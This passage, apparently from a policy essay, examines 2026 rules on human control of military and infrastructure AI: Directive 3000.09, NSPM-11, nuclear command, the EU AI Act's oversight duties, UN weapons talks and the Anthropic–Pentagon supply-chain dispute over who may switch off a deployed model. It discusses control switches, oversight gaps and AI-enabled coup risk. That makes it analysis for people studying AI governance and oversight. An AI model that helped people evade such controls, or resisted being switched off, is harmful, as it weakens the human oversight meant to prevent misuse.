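The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, or to any system that is not itself a weapon. Maven proposes targets but does not fire weapons, so the directive presumably does not cover it. The Pentagon could therefore comply fully with the directive without ever reviewing the software that listed the school in Minab. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system, and that the rules should define it as one.

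### A new memorandum and a missing update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster and requires their AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but does not specify who must have that ability or how quickly they must be able to act.

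NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as pending.

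No updated directive seems to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version appears to still be in force. The Pentagon could have revised it without publishing the result, although a 2023 law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change.

It had already approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, without releasing it to the public. The doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV carried its report in June. According to Bloomberg, a new chapter says that humans initiate actions today, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human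 oversight, keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, though it does not supply them.

A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter a possible future. But the official did not explain which decisions count as critical. Phalanx also selects and hits targets by algorithm, so the second claim is true only if that kind of algorithm does not count as AI.

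Developers do not always follow existing policies closely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, which come from a memo and are not binding. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, the office that helps teach these principles had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

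Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would spell out what human judgement requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft will not be binding unless Congress passes it and the president signs it.

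### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been more explicit about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement, and neither country can check whether the other keeps to it. The following month, an American defence act made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

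In December 2025, the UN General Assembly called on nuclear-armed states to declare publicly that humans will keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI, and that these systems will not initiate a nuclear attack themselves. The resolution is not legally binding. Well over 100 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

Requiring a human to make the launch decision leaves open how much AI may shape the warnings and advice behind it. A president needs to know whether an attack is under way, who launched it, how many missiles are coming, what the options for responding are and how much time is left. AI could supply or filter all of this information. If an AI warning system gave one false alarm per decade and leaders recognized nine out of ten as false, the country would still start a nuclear war by mistake about once a century, even with a human making every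 decision.

In 2024, a framework accompanying Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 forbade agencies to remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, so it covered the information a president receives as well as the launch. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though the classified annex it ordered may. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not keep AI out of nuclear targeting, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed doing so in a separate bill.

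Banning AI from early warning altogether could also be dangerous, because software that compares satellite and radar data might expose a false alarm that people miss. A more useful rule would guarantee leaders at least one source of information that no AI system has processed.

### Europe's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed oversight duty for infrastructure. It classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Operators must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

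These duties cover much of what makes an override work, but the act sets no response times, so a regulator would have to decide whether 30 seconds' warning of a disconnection is enough for effective oversight. A stop button that brings the system to a safe state is reasonable to require for a chlorine pump, but may be impossible to provide for a controller balancing a grid in a storm.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure. The act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government might argue that its emergency control of a power grid qualifies. In the United States, the guidance that CISA and its partners wrote for operational technology is voluntary.

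### Two more years of talks at the UN

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. When the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia opposed this. All members have to agree, so the conference settled on two more years of work on proposals, which may or may not be binding.

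The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked states to draft binding rules within a year. It wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and otherwise restrict them to military objectives. Such a ban would be directly relevant to misuse, because a leader who wants to seize power or crush an opposition needs weapons that work against people, and Phalanx would be of little use to him. But the convention applies to armed conflicts and excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so a new protocol under it might not cover a president who sent armed drones against demonstrators in his own capital.

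### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While these talks went on, Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over who could set limits on a model already in use. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and in September it demanded to use the model for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

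The Pentagon would not accept those two. On 27 February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk the following week. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The officer also barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

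Hegseth relied on two laws that send challenges to different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under that law, finding that the law did not extend to a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

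The other law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under this law. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

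The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, so a remote off switch mattered less in the case than one might expect.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision seems to have become public by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its own work and its contractors' work. The ruling does not bar the products from the rest of the federal government, and Lin's judgment was still in effect when the appeals court ruled.

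### Who should hold the switch?

NSPM-11, signed during the litigation, makes the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed.

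A commander has good reasons to want this rule. If a supplier can switch off the model that guides his air defence, his troops' lives depend on the company's lawyers and on how the company reacts to a political dispute. A spy could also disable the army's equipment by stealing the company's credentials, and a foreign government could pressure the company's executives to do the same. The ban on unapproved changes also protects test results, which a supplier could make worthless by updating the model overnight.

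The company's executives are also unelected. Davidson and colleagues list the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and a chief executive who could disable the army at a critical moment would have a powerful means of carrying one out.

The argument for letting a supplier switch the system off is that this restores a little of the protection lost when automation replaces soldiers and operators, who can refuse orders. The supplier does not report to the commander, and it has a reputation to lose. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from looking for other suppliers, but the public learned from it what the Pentagon wanted. The refusals during Watergate had much the same effect. The public is less likely to hear of such a demand if the state alone controls the switch and suppliers know they may lose their contracts for setting limits.

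A supplier is a weak check, however, because it earns money by cooperating and, under zero data retention, may never learn how the government uses its model.

The two sides are partly arguing about different powers. A company that disables a model during an operation can get soldiers killed, whereas one that refuses in advance to sell it for certain uses leaves the commander free to plan without it. The commander's case is very strong against a sudden shutdown and much weaker against an open refusal, yet the designation punished Anthropic for restrictions that the Pentagon knew about. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude, so it could probably accept a compromise in which a supplier may withdraw after 180 days' notice. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to buy models from multiple vendors, which makes any one company's withdrawal less dangerous.

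Who should hold the switch also depends on what the system does. Switching off missile defence exposes a ship, so nobody outside the chain of command should be able to do it suddenly. By contrast, a program that searches citizens' messages can usually be switched off safely, or at worst with a delay to an investigation. A court could hold that switch with little military harm, and would be a better holder than a company because it has a public duty and can demand evidence. NSPM-11 prohibits unauthorised or unlawful surveillance but gives no court or other independent body a means of stopping it.

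The appeals court's reasoning creates another difficulty for AI that refuses unlawful orders. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, a supplier who trains it to refuse to help with a coup takes a legal risk unless the government has agreed to that refusal. A government planning to misuse the model would have strong reasons to withhold its agreement, even though one with honest intentions could easily give it.

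### Would the rules catch the person in charge?

Misuse is easiest when the same people can waive a rule and keep the evidence of a breach.

| Rule | Who can change or waive it | What might expose misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's leaders, who must tell Congress of changes | Yearly reports to Congress on autonomous weapons, until 2029 |
| NSPM-11 | The president | Reviews within the government |
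| American policy on nuclear launch | Congress | Very little, since an order from the president complies with it |
| EU AI Act | The EU's legislators | Logs and incident reports, from December 2027 |

Directive 3000.09 requires protection against interference by "unauthorized parties", but this does not cover an authorised commander who misuses a weapon. The officials who approve new weapons all serve under the president. Their review might stop a dangerous design, and the reports to Congress might reveal an alarming one, but neither covers the orders that a weapon later receives. The records of target selection proposed in the Senate committee's draft would help an investigator much more, if someone outside the Pentagon could demand them.

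NSPM-11 forbids the use of AI for censorship and holds commanders at every level accountable. It also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a citizen under illegal surveillance would have to rely on other laws. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights mere "lip service". This criticism is harsh, since the prohibitions are explicit, but the president can dismiss the officials who must enforce them.

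The European act would do better, though it would not prevent misuse. Suppose the official who blacks out a region on election day works in an EU country in 2028. The act requires that the person overseeing the grid controller have the authority to stop it, but she may also report to that official. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the act requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for other uses, including disconnecting a city. As adopted in 2024, it also exempts infrastructure from the assessment of how a system affects fundamental rights, which public bodies must make before they use other high-risk systems.

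Blaming a malfunction would be riskier for the official, however, because operators have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, and regulators can demand them. A supplier must report serious incidents to the national regulator, and if the official publicly blames its product, the supplier has a strong reason to show that the product did what he told it to. But the act counts a disruption of infrastructure as serious only if it is irreversible, and power usually comes back, so the supplier may not have to report a blackout. It would have to if the system had caused a death during the blackout. The act requires the regulator to be independent, but the regulator is still part of the state that the official serves.

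American plans would place more automated force under one headquarters. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on an internal memo she obtained, dated 30 November, which sets a target of October 2027 for the command to begin operating. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. One command may be easier for Congress to inspect than dozens of programmes, but Davidson and colleagues warn against letting any one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The milestones Vincent reports include a date for nominating the commander, but none for deciding who outside the command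 may read its systems' logs.
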